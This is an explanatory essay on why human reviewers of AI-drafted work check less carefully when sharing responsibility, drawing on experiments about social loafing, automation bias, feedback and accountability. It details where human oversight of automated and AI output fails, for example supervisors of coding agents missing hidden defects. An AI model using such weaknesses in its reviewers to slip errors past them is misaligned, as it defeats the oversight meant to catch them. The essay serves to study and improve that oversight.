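Nihei, Terashima and colleagues (2002) cite books on industrial safety and human error that claim double-checking is sometimes hazardous in inspection work. They also note that other researchers have found pairs to perform better than individuals, as Cymek's teams did. Free riding reduces the benefit of a second reviewer, but two reviewers do worse than one only when it is severe.

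### What reviewers learn about one another

Kerr and Bruun's third experiment examined how people learn from performance feedback whether their group needs them. Reviewers may learn the same thing when an organisation publishes their accuracy scores. A reviewer who learns that she catches half of all errors and her colleague catches 90% has a reason to leave the work to him. Telling each reviewer only their own score would avoid this, but it would also remove the comparison with co-workers that raised effort in Harkins's experiments.

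People may also hold back when they see a colleague doing too little. Shepperd describes a 1983 experiment by Kerr in which people pumped air to reach a set target, either individually or with a capable partner. When the partner worked hard, people did less than those working individually, which is free riding. They also did less when the partner slacked, apparently because they didn't want to do his share of the work. Psychologists call this the sucker effect.

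In a further condition, people worked individually beside someone who was capable but made little effort, and they tried as hard as people without such a neighbour. So people minded a partner's laziness only when he stood to benefit from their work, and he was not simply setting a bad example.

Both effects could arise if the company let the three managers see one another's entries in the audit log. If the others saw that the first manager had spent four hours on the report, they might decide that it needs no more reading. The first manager might stop spending four hours after seeing that the third had spent 40 seconds. It may be better to show the log only to a supervisor, who could still use it to question the third manager.

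Making each reviewer necessary is a more direct remedy. *Effort Gains in Occupational Teams* (2018) reports laboratory evidence that people who feel indispensable can work harder in a team than alone, partly because they don't want to let the others down. The company could make its managers indispensable by giving each a third of the pages.

But dividing the pages also removes the second and third chances to catch an error. Splitting is worthwhile only if sharing has made the three managers so careless that together they catch fewer errors than one careful reader would, or if they read much better when they have fewer pages. The company could instead have everyone read the whole report but give each manager the main responsibility for catching one kind of error, such as wrong figures, unsupported claims or missing hazards.

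### When evaluation makes the work worse

Evaluation can make reviewers do worse on some tasks, even when they know that their work matters. In an experiment on listing uses for a common object, researchers asked some people for as many uses as possible and others for uses that were as creative as possible. They led some people to believe that their lists could be evaluated and others that the lists would be pooled. People trying to list many uses did better when they expected that they could be evaluated, but those trying to be creative did better when they expected pooling.

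The researchers had set out to reconcile work on loafing with work on creativity, including Teresa Amabile's, which suggested that people are more creative when they don't expect evaluation. This may be because people who expect to be judged, even if they are trying hard, choose safe ideas over odd ones or think about the judge instead of the problem.

Jackson and Williams found a similar reversal with computer mazes in 1985. People did better on simple mazes when the experimenters kept their scores separate from a co-worker's, but better on complex mazes when the experimenters combined the scores.

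Jackson and Williams drew their explanation from research on social facilitation. The prospect of evaluation arouses people, and arousal strengthens whatever response comes most readily. This helps in a simple maze, where the first turn that comes to mind is usually right. In a complex maze that turn is often wrong, and a person who feels less pressure is more likely to notice. Pooling the scores relaxes people, which worsens performance when the task needs only effort but can improve it when the task needs thought.

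In *Social loafing and social facilitation*, Griffith, Fichman and Moreland (1989) had 64 students work on computer mazes, either alone or with an experimenter's assistant who played on a separate computer. Only some students' scores were identifiable. Performance depended on how complex the maze was, whether anyone else was there, what consequences students expected and how socially anxious the task made them. The role of anxiety suggests that the same accuracy score might help one reviewer concentrate but distract another.

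A task can be laborious without being complex in this sense. Harkins's harder vigilance task had people count twice as many signals, which is tiring, but they still knew how to do it, and the experimenter's evaluation still helped them. Difficulty also depends on the person, since a chapter that a manager can barely follow may be routine for a toxicologist.

Reviewing a safety report involves all these kinds of work. Comparing its totals with the tables in an annex is like solving a simple maze, so evaluation should help. Working out why an unfamiliar statistical model gives an implausible result is closer to a complex maze. Thinking of a hazard that the AI system has left out is more like finding a creative use for a knife. The company might therefore score each manager on checking the figures, then hold a discussion without individual scores to look for missing hazards. The experiments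 did not test this arrangement, and some managers could free ride in the discussion. This is less of a worry because Harkins and Petty found that people did not loaf on difficult tasks.

### The average loss and what changes it

In 1993 Steven Karau and Kipling Williams published a meta-analysis of 78 studies of social loafing. On average, people working collectively put in 0.44 standard deviations less effort than people working individually. If effort follows a bell curve, a typical member of a group tries less hard than about 67% of people working individually. That is a moderate loss, but the average covers very different situations.

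The strongest influences on the size of the loss were whether people's work could be evaluated, how well they expected their co-workers to perform, how meaningful they found the task, and their culture. People loafed when they expected their co-workers to do well, which fits the idea that they felt dispensable.

Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021), in *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, found no overall effect of teamwork on effort in a much larger meta-analysis of 622 effect sizes from 320,632 people. This doesn't refute the earlier average, because they deliberately combined studies of people working less hard in teams with studies of people working harder. Those losses and gains can cancel out, and the balance depends partly on which kind of experiment researchers have chosen to run.

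In the newer analysis, effort again depended on evaluation potential and on whether people thought the team needed their contribution. It also depended on whether they could compare themselves with others. Task meaningfulness made no reliable difference, contrary to Torka and colleagues' prediction and the 1993 result. So an organisation has better grounds for making each reviewer necessary than for relying on telling them how much the work matters.

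Torka and colleagues also compared people's behavior with their own reports of it. People who worked harder in a team reported doing so, but those who worked less hard did not report a loss. The company would therefore learn little by asking its managers whether they read less closely when they share a report, because even a confident "no" would not be evidence.

### The link that a signature leaves broken

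Karau and Williams explained loafing with the Collective Effort Model, which treats motivation as a chain of beliefs. A person works hard in a group if she believes that her effort will improve her own performance, that her performance will improve the group's, that a better group performance will bring the group a better outcome, and that this outcome will bring her something she values. In theories of this type, the strengths of the links multiply, so one very weak link leaves little motivation however strong the others are.

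Suppose the third manager has a 20% chance of catching a particular error if he skims the report and a 70% chance if he reads it closely. Close reading raises his own chance by 50 percentage points, but it helps the group only if both colleagues have missed the error. If each colleague has a 70% chance of catching it, both will miss it 9% of the time, so his close reading raises the group's chance by only 4.5 points. If half of the errors that get past all three are later discovered, he reduces the risk of trouble over this error by about 2.3 points.

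The last step is whether trouble for the company becomes trouble for him. He may expect a reprimand or worse if he has signed, whereas he may expect to escape one if he hasn't. The signature ties his own outcome more closely to the company's, but his reading still has as little effect on the quality of the report as before. An afternoon of close reading is still a lot of effort to reduce his risk of a reprimand by 2.3 points, particularly if he can share the blame with two other signatories.

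A signature should work better when there is only one reader. On the same assumptions, a sole manager who reads closely would reduce the risk by 25 points, about eleven times as much. The signature's effect still depends on errors being discovered.

An accuracy score based on seeded errors links the manager's effort more directly to consequences. Close reading raises his expected score from 20% to 70% whatever his colleagues do, and nobody has to wait for the regulator to find a mistake. Shepperd and Taylor argue more generally that evaluating people individually turns a collective task into an individual one. But Kerr and Bruun's participants were also identifiable, and they still made less effort when the group didn't need them. The score therefore has to matter enough to the manager to outweigh his belief that others will catch the real errors.

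Shepperd and Taylor tested the link between individual and group performance directly. They asked 103 students, who believed they were working in groups, to list uses for a knife. Some learned that they would win pizza or cinema tickets if their group finished in the top 10% of 40 groups. These students received false feedback after each of four practice rounds. For half of them, the feedback kept the group close to the target throughout and placed it in the 84th percentile after the last round. For the others, the group fell from the 86th percentile to the 49th, so that even great effort by one member seemed unlikely to win the prize.

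Students worked hard without individual evaluation when they believed their own performance could make the difference. In a second experiment, they worked hard when they believed the group's performance would determine the group's outcome. Both results support the model and suggest that a reviewer who expects the company to ignore his corrections will soon stop looking for errors.

The model's breadth is also a weakness. Shepperd and Taylor argue that it can explain virtually every study of loafing, and they allow for rewards that an observer can't see, such as a sense of duty or the respect of others. Because researchers can always add another reward after the fact, the model is hard to prove wrong. It is most useful when they change one link and predict the result in advance, as Shepperd and Taylor did.

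The first link, between effort and performance, also needs attention, and a signature does little to strengthen it. The third manager may have no access to the test data behind the figure on page 30. He could then read the page five times, knowing that his career depends on it, and still not discover that the figure is wrong.

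## Pairs monitoring an automated plant, with and without individual feedback

The third manager can't check the figure on page 30 without the test data. Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin designed a task in which people could check, mainly to see whether they would. Participants supervised an automated chemical plant on a computer screen, and the readings they needed to verify each of its decisions were two clicks away.

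In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) ran two experiments in which participants checked the automation while doing other tasks. Some participants worked alone. Others shared the checking with a partner and expected the experimenters to evaluate only the team's performance. A third group also had partners but expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment.

| Group | Cross-checks by each person | Failures each person found | Combined result of the pair |
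|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | Baseline | Baseline | Not applicable |
| Pair, only team performance evaluated | Significantly fewer | 25% fewer | No better than one person alone |
| Pair, individual feedback expected | About the same | About the same | Better than one person alone |

Pairs did better than one person only when their members expected individual feedback. People who expected it checked about as carefully as people working alone.

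### What counted as a check

In an earlier experiment with this kind of task, reported in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) tested 36 people, all but one of them students, either alone or in pairs. The experiment had no feedback group. Each participant ordered chemicals by working out the difference between two numbers, changed coolant by opening and closing valves in the right sequence, and monitored the automation. Members of a pair shared only the monitoring.

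For each reaction chamber, the automation displayed a diagnosis, such as a high temperature, and the action it was about to take. Participants could see the underlying readings only by clicking on them. Every diagnosis depended on two readings, and the experimenters counted a check as full only if the participant opened both. If a participant did nothing for five seconds, the next chamber replaced the current one. Each click gave the participant three more seconds.

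For pairs, the experimenters counted a decision as checked if at least one member had opened both readings. The partners sat side by side with a partition between them, so neither could see what the other was doing. They knew that both would get credit if either caught an error.

The session lasted 48 minutes and included 144 decisions. People working alone fully checked an average of 112, while each member of a pair checked 85, about 25% fewer. Together, pairs covered 125, but the difference from people working alone was not statistically significant.

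As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more and members of pairs slightly less. Pairs outperformed people working alone during the first eight minutes, but their lead almost vanished for most of the remaining time. A short trial could therefore make double-checking look more useful than it will be in a month.

Members of pairs knew they weren't solely responsible for the monitoring, but they reported about as much motivation to do it well as people working alone. The computer recorded every click they made but, as in the cheering experiments, this did not raise effort because participants believed only the group result counted.

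### How much of the second person's contribution can disappear

If two people work independently and each finds a share *p* of all failures, together they find 1 − (1 − *p*)² of them. If sharing the work makes each find 25% fewer, the pair finds 1 − (1 − 0.75*p*)².

| One person working alone finds | Pair finds, with no loss of effort | Pair finds, if each member finds 25% fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 61% |
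| 70% | 91% | 77% |
| 90% | 99% | 89% |

In the middle row, the second person should add 21 percentage points but adds only 7, so loafing removes about two-thirds of the benefit. In the bottom row, loafing removes the whole benefit, and the pair does slightly worse than one person.

If one person working alone detects a proportion *p* of failures, a pair stops being better than that person when each member's detection rate falls to 1 − √(1 − *p*). For people who would find 70% of failures alone, that rate is about 45%, a fall of roughly a third. For people who would find 90%, it is about 68%, a fall of only a quarter. Loafing is therefore most likely to cancel the whole benefit of pairing when the checkers are good, because a second good checker has little to add.

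The same formula gives a rough estimate of the loss in the 2016 experiment. People working alone checked 78% of decisions, so two people working independently would have covered about 95%, or 137 decisions. The real pairs covered 125. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey concluded that loafing can fully offset the gain from a second person, but these averages suggest that it removed about half of that gain. The experiment had too few participants to establish whether the remaining gain was real or due to chance.

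Engineers rely on this arithmetic when they install backup components, but people, unlike components, know when they have a backup and may be less reliable as a result. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation from Sagan's 2004 article on nuclear security that assumes each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Under this assumption, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

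People don't always loaf, even when they know that only the team's result counts. In the first of Cymek's image-search experiments, where partners could not see each other's marks, people working alone found 40% of the targets. The formula predicts 64% for a pair, and the actual pairs found 71%. These participants had no other tasks, while the plant operators also had to order chemicals and change coolant. Cymek suggests that the heavier workload may have made loafing worse, although the experiments differed in other ways too. Managers who approve reports between meetings are more like the plant operators, since they also have other work to do.

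### What the promise of feedback changed

Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had already tested the remedy with 46 people in the same three kinds of group. Members of ordinary pairs checked the automation less than people in the other groups and were more likely to miss failures that occurred without warning. Participants in the third group expected the experimenters to track their individual monitoring and tell them the results afterwards, which reduced the loafing. Recovery was fuller in the 2018 experiments, but all this evidence comes from closely related studies at one university, so a replication elsewhere would be valuable.

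One partner's check was enough to catch a failure whether or not the pair expected individual feedback, so each person had just as much reason to leave the work to the other. Participants who expected feedback checked anyway, which is encouraging because Kerr and Bruun found free riding among people who were fully identifiable. However, Cymek's teams had only two members, and the promise of feedback might not be enough in a larger team, where each person matters less.

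The promise also combined at least two possible motives, since participants could expect the experimenter to judge them and could look forward to learning how well they had done. Harkins's experiments suggest that either motive can raise effort, but the plant experiments did not separate them. A company therefore can't tell from these results whether a score from a manager would work as well if the manager didn't share it.

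Participants were due to receive feedback only after the experiment, so it can't have taught them anything while they were working. The improvement came from expecting feedback alone. The experiments did not test whether receiving a score makes people better at finding failures, or how long the effect of expecting one lasts. A manager who expects a score on Monday may read more closely that day, but she may stop if the score never arrives or nobody mentions it again.

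Long shifts could make feedback more important. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the circuit-board researchers predict a much greater loss of motivation when shifts are long, tasks are routine and workers receive little monitoring or feedback. This prediction fits the way members of pairs checked less and less over 48 minutes, and the researchers want to test it on skilled workers in real workplaces.

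### Two people who trust the same machine

The formula also assumes that one person's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. This assumption can fail even when both people try hard, particularly if they rely on the same automated advice. Skitka's second NASA experiment is therefore a useful comparison. In it, 48 students flew a simulated aircraft alone and 96 worked in two-person crews.

In each crew, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems. Both were responsible for watching the gauges and the map. As in the first experiment, the automated monitor failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

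On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second crew member did not significantly change either number. If each person working alone erred at these rates, two people working independently should together miss only about 0.6 events and follow about 1.8 wrong instructions.

Loafing could explain why this did not happen. The computer recorded one set of button presses for the whole crew, so the record would not show if a co-pilot stopped watching. But Skitka did not measure how much each person monitored, and the co-pilots may have been too busy with their multiplication to watch. Or both members may have watched carefully but believed the monitor when it was wrong, in which case the promise of feedback might not have helped.

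Skitka also tried three kinds of training. One group learned that they could verify the monitor's instructions, and a second that they must. The third also heard an explanation of how people over-rely on automation and what errors result. The third group followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for the first group and 3.31 for the second. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no significant effect, and none of the training reduced the number of missed events.

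These results suggest that a company should explain to its managers how its AI system tends to go wrong, since telling them to check everything may accomplish little. Even the best-trained group followed more than two of the six wrong instructions.

### Checking one after another

The plant operators worked at the same time, but the three managers approve the report in turn. Cymek and Manzey studied checking in turn in 2022, in two experiments in which people again had several tasks at once. As Cymek describes them, the two members of each pair checked the quality of chemicals one after the other. Neither loafed when the second person could not see the first person's verdicts. When the second could see them and the first was highly reliable, the second checked much less and missed more defects than people working alone. The second checkers did not use the time they saved to work harder on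 their other task.

In both experiments, pairs still found more defects than people working alone. Loafing by the second checker reduced the benefit of a double check but, unlike in the 2018 experiments, did not eliminate it.

Passing on the verdicts may make the first checker more careful, knowing that a colleague will see them. In Cymek's later image searches, first inspectors whose marks went to a partner spent 8.9 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. To try to get this benefit without tempting the second manager to skim, a company could show her the first manager's corrections only after she has submitted her own.

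Some evidence supports keeping the checks separate. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to identify trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Because everyone had a partner, the study did not test whether either method was better than one person checking alone.

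Working together may nevertheless make people more careful about using AI. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), people wrote software with an AI system, alone or with a human partner. Those with a partner used a smaller share of AI-generated code, though this does not show that they found more of its mistakes. They felt most responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions when both partners could see all the prompts and responses. Participants described this visibility as social pressure, which the plant operators behind their partitions did not feel.

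### When people check but miss the failure

In Cymek and colleagues' circuit-board experiment, students who worked after a robot found fewer defects than students who worked alone, although they searched just as much of each board. The experiment had no feedback condition, so it did not test whether expecting a score would have closed the gap. To do so, the score would probably have had to be based on defects found rather than area searched.

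Cymek and colleagues compare their result with a 2007 study of airline pilots by Sarter and others. Most of the pilots looked at the display of the autopilot's mode but failed to notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. A plant operator could likewise open both readings without comparing them with the diagnosis. The 2018 experiments are more persuasive than a count of clicks alone, because people who expected feedback also found more failures than members of ordinary pairs did.

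The plant was also unusually easy to check, since participants knew which two readings would settle each question. People supervising AI agents often don't know what evidence they need. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents. These supervisors ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though their success at detecting defects varied substantially. If an employer promised them feedback on how many tests they ran, they might well run more and still miss the defect.

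## Students and pilots told they would answer for their decisions

The plant operators in Cymek's experiments checked more carefully when they expected to learn how well they had each done. Other researchers have warned people that they will have to explain themselves to someone, a condition psychologists call accountability. Accountability is more demanding than being scored, because the person has to give reasons as well as accept a judgment.

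In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University, Wilkins (2019) distinguishes accountability from responsibility. Responsibility is an obligation to do something, while accountability is a readiness to explain what one did. The third manager is responsible for reading the safety report even if nobody mentions it to him again. He is accountable if he expects his supervisor to ask why he believed the figure on page 30.

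### Accountable for what?

In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment on accountability that used a simulated flight task. Students again worked with a fallible automated monitor. The researchers made some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions, their tracking of the moving target or the speed of their responses. A fifth group was not accountable for anything.

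Students held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but those held accountable for tracking or speed did not.

The students improved only when they expected to answer for something that required checking. A general feeling of being watched can't explain this, because all four accountable groups expected to answer to someone and only two improved. Tracking took more constant attention than anything else in Skitka's version of the task, so students who had to answer for it had good reason to look away from the gauges. Answering for speed may conflict with checking more directly, because the quickest response to an instruction is to obey it, and looking at the gauge first takes a second or two.

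Harkins and Jackson's participants loafed when nobody could judge their lists. Students held accountable for speed did expect to be judged, but on the wrong thing. Managers are in a similar position when their company praises them for clearing the queue.

The 2000 experiment is fairly good evidence that accountability can direct people's effort towards a particular goal, at least over a single session, though Wilkins treats the question as open.

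Accountability also seems to have worked where telling people to check did not. In Skitka's experiment with two-person crews, telling students that they must verify every instruction had little effect. The experimenters had not warned these students that they would have to explain any failure to check. This comparison is between separate experiments, so it is only suggestive.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance. They attributed commission errors partly to people not taking in the contrary evidence and partly to their believing that the machine's judgment was better. Accountability can give people a reason to look at a gauge, but it is less clear why it would affect whether they trust the gauge or the machine. Accountability may have reduced commission errors mainly among students who would otherwise not have looked.

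*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier paper from the same research group, reached a similar conclusion. In a simulated cockpit study of two groups, people who perceived themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias. This is not an independent replication, because the researchers and the type of task were the same. The finding also concerns perceived accountability, which people can feel without a warning from an experimenter and can lack despite one.

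### Professional pilots

In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 professional pilots who were used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. They flew simulated flights during which the automation sometimes failed without warning or gave a false message. The researchers told only some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance.

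The warning made no significant difference. The researchers then found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

This second finding is a correlation, because nobody assigned pilots at random to feel accountable. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. Pilots who remember catching a fault may also be more inclined to describe themselves as accountable. The researchers made the comparison after the fact, which increases the risk of a chance finding. The result is a good reason to run another experiment, but it does not show that making pilots feel accountable would reduce their errors.

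The warning may have helped students but not pilots because pilots already feel accountable whenever they fly. They hold licences that they can lose, and examiners regularly test them in simulators much like the one in the experiment. A researcher's warning would then add little, whereas a student taking part for course credit has no such background. This explanation fits the correlation, since pilots evidently differed in how accountable they felt even though the warning had little effect. But it is not very reassuring, because if pilots arrived feeling accountable, that feeling did not prevent the errors they made.

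The sample was also too small for the lack of a significant difference to mean much. In Skitka's experiment with crews, students' omission errors had a standard deviation of 1.81. If pilots vary as much, researchers with 12 or 13 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if accountability prevented about 2.1 of the six errors, which is more than the average student made. If a warning had cut pilots' errors by a third, the researchers would probably not have detected the effect.

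The tasks differed too. Students had just learned that the gauges were always right and that the monitor could be wrong. The pilots had years of experience with automation that rarely fails, and those with more experience were more likely to miss its failures. In one scenario, a message reported an engine fire although the other engine indications were normal. Every pilot who received the message shut down the engine, so accountability could not have made the groups differ on that event. Afterwards, the pilots said that such a message would not be enough by itself to establish a fire.

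The small sample is the simplest explanation, and it would be enough on its own. A better test would use many more pilots and ask both groups, before they flew, how accountable they felt. If the warning did not change their answers, it failed to make pilots feel more accountable. If it changed their answers but not their errors, feeling accountable probably does not reduce errors.

### Careful thought and defensive agreement

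Accountability can also encourage people to look for a decision that is easy to defend, which is not always the most accurate one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began studying this in the 1980s, found that the effect depends on when people learn they are accountable and on whom they must answer to.

In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock had people read the evidence in a murder case. People usually gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those told beforehand that they would have to justify their verdicts avoided this, but those told only after reading the evidence did not, because they had already formed an impression of the case.

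People reviewing an AI system's work often read the system's own conclusion first. A manager who knows in advance that she will have to justify approving an AI-drafted report may read it more sceptically. If her company asks for her reasons only after she has approved it, she may just write a good defence of what the report says.

In 1989, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger described three ways of coping with accountability, after asking people for their views on controversial political issues. People who knew what their audience thought tended to shift their views towards the audience's. People who didn't know tended to think in more complex ways and consider objections the audience might raise. People who had already committed to a position tended to collect further arguments for it, which the researchers called defensive bolstering.

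Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this work in 1999 and concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought when people learn of it before they form an opinion. It also helps if they do not know the audience's views, and if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask and cares more about how people decide than about any particular result.

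Wilkins objects that accountability helps only when the audience is unknown, whereas most employees know who will question them. But Lerner and Tetlock's condition is that the audience's views are unknown, not its identity. The managers may know their supervisor well without knowing what she thinks of this report. If she has spent months promoting the AI system and plainly hopes they will approve its work, the condition fails. They could then satisfy her by agreeing with the system, and accountability might increase commission errors.

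It is also unclear whether agreeing with a machine is easier to defend than agreeing with a person. "I followed the approved system" may be a good excuse in some organisations but embarrassing to admit in others. People generally rely more on advisers they know to be accurate. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla consider it unclear whether knowing an algorithm's accuracy rate has the same effect as knowing a human adviser's, particularly in settings with greater accountability. They treat companies' financial reporting as one such setting.

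### Judging the method or the result

Under process accountability, people have to justify how they reached a decision, while under outcome accountability they are judged only on how it turned out. In a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw, people who expected to be judged on how they had decided were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing product. People who answer for results have a stronger motive to show that their original decision was right, and they can try to do so by continuing to back it.

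Outcome accountability also works less well when serious errors are rare. Suppose one AI-drafted report in 50 contains a serious error, and a manager who reads closely catches 70% of them. The table shows her chance of a clean record after 20 reports, even if every error she misses is later discovered.

| How the manager checks | Chance that she lets through a serious error in any one report | Chance of a clean record after 20 reports |
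|---|---|---|
| Approves without reading | 2% | 67% |
| Reads closely | 0.6% | 89% |

A manager who reads nothing will probably look perfect, while about one in nine careful managers will have to explain a failure. A supervisor could tell the two kinds of manager apart within minutes by asking how they had checked a particular figure.

Process accountability can also fail if the supervisor is satisfied with a description of the procedure. A manager who knows she will have to list the steps she took may focus on completing the list. The supervisor needs to ask about the contents of the report and know enough to recognise a poor answer, which is one reason Lerner and Tetlock's condition of a well-informed audience matters so much in reviewing. A supervisor who relies on the same AI system to understand the report can hardly meet that condition.

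Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did not compare process with outcome accountability. Students who had to answer for their accuracy were accountable for a result, but they could largely control it because the gauges and the map showed the right response.

### Later tests

Three later studies took accountability into other kinds of task, and they vary a good deal in how much they say about checking.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 undergraduates identify targets in a simulated combat task with the help of an automated aid. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others, and some students in each group were made accountable.

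Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. Shah and Bliss concluded that accountability may offset some of the harm from unreliable automation. Their result is closer to reviewing than most because it concerns errors that people should have caught. However, the four conditions had only about 13 students each if the groups were equal in size, so a difference could easily appear or vanish by chance. The students also had plenty of reason to doubt an aid that was wrong four times in ten. Reviewers have much less reason to doubt a system that is wrong once in 50 reports, so accountability would have to keep them alert through long runs of correct work.

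Wilkins asked whether accountability still works when no authority figure is present. He notes that in earlier studies the researcher posed as an authority and stayed during the experiment, which is more supervision than most employees get. In his own study, he posed as a research aide who knew little about it.

Forty students played a 16-minute game in which they ran one hospital and a computer ran another. Each hospital scored a point for every patient it treated, and the hospitals could lend each other doctors, nurses and surgeons. Half of the students read in their training slides that an expert would interview them afterwards about their strategies. The other half were told that no data could be collected because a hard drive had broken, and an unplugged drive lay in view beside the computer to make the story believable.

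| Average result | Expected an interview | Believed no data were being collected |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the computer | 13.9 | 9.3 |
| Patients treated by the student | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated by the computer | 58.0 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.6 | 135.8 |

Students who expected an interview lent significantly more staff to the computer. The computer treated about five more patients as a result, but the students treated three fewer, and the total did not differ significantly. Wilkins interprets the lending as greater engagement with the whole system. It could equally show that students wanted to seem cooperative when they met the interviewer, which would be closer to the conformity Tetlock described.

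The two groups did not differ significantly in how hard they said they had worked. Students who expected an interview did not feel better prepared to justify their decisions, rating their preparedness at 5.55 out of 7, compared with 5.95 for the others. The warning clearly changed what people did, even without an authority figure in the room. But the game contained no faulty advice, so it can't show whether accountability helps people catch a machine's mistakes.

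The study also compared students who expected to justify their choices with students who thought nobody would ever see them. Employees are rarely in the second group's position, since their employer usually has some record of their work. Wilkins's result may be due as much to the students' belief that someone was recording the game as to their expectation of an interview. A third group, whose results were recorded but who expected no interview, would have separated the two effects.

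The third study, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat's *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, concerns a more selective kind of deference. In an earlier survey experiment, they found that Dutch participants were more willing to follow advice that matched their stereotypes about a group. They proposed repeating the experiment and telling a randomly chosen set of participants, before they decided, that they would be accountable. The timing follows Tetlock's work. Their conference abstract gives the design and hypothesis but no results, so it is not evidence that accountability reduces the bias.

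The bias may change with circumstances. It did not appear in a version of the earlier experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who took part shortly after a scandal over the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits. The scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination, but civil servants differ from ordinary citizens in many other ways, and researchers could not randomly assign exposure to the scandal.

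### Overriding AI advice that is right

People also reject good advice, a problem that these accountability studies mostly leave aside but that more recent research on AI advice has examined closely. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, varied how an AI system presented its advice rather than whether people had to answer for following it. The AI was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of decisions, but the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those cases.

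| Out of 100 decisions | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person followed the advice | 54.2 | 15.3 |
| Person overrode the advice | 20.8 | 9.7 |

Participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing which advice to reject. Even if they had found the right answer every time they rejected wrong advice, they would have been correct in about 64 of 100 decisions, compared with 75 if they had accepted all the advice. Richer presentations of the advice changed how often people followed it but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

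Accountability could easily do the same. Suppose a warning made these participants reject a tenth of the advice they would otherwise have followed, without helping them choose which advice to reject. They would avoid about 1.5 wrong decisions but make 5.4 new ones, so their score would fall from about 64 to 60. An experimenter who measured only how much wrong advice people accepted would conclude that accountability had worked.

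Skitka's students had accurate gauges, so those who took more care could tell when the monitor was wrong. Without such evidence, a more anxious reviewer may simply reject more. The company could make this worse by requiring managers to justify every approval but never a correction, because their safest course is then to query every figure they can't personally confirm, including the correct ones.

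## Physicians and recruiters given responsibility statements

Many organisations simply tell reviewers that they are responsible, without questioning them. A manager opening the AI-drafted safety report might first have to click "I accept" under a sentence that makes her answerable for approving it. Researchers have tested such statements in two experiments, one with physicians and one with students playing recruiters, all working with automated advice. The statements did not clearly improve decisions in either experiment.

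### Physicians with advice from GPT-5.2

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) recruited 105 licensed physicians through a Chinese online platform and randomly assigned them to four groups. Excluding nine who failed attention checks left 24 in each group. Every physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. For each case, physicians gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, they could change their answer.

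Three of the groups acknowledged a statement about responsibility before they began and saw matching prompts as they worked. In one group, the physician bore full responsibility for the diagnosis. In another, the physician shared it equally with the AI's developers. In the third, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic", prompts about responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group saw no statement.

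| Who was responsible | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned (control) | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician alone | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Physician and developers equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic, with prompts at disagreements | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Physicians in the dynamic group got about one and a quarter more cases right out of ten than the control group. If the prompts had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large only about four times in a thousand (P = .004), and the result remains statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons between groups. Physicians who shared responsibility equally got about one fewer right than the control group, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (P = .07), and Liu and Wu call it suggestive.

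Full responsibility made almost no difference to average accuracy, but the experiment had too few people to rule out an increase of almost ten percentage points or a decrease of almost nine.

The last column shows calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Liu and Wu converted seven-point confidence ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so a rating of 4 became 0.5. They scored a correct diagnosis as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then took the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, which means a lower number is better.

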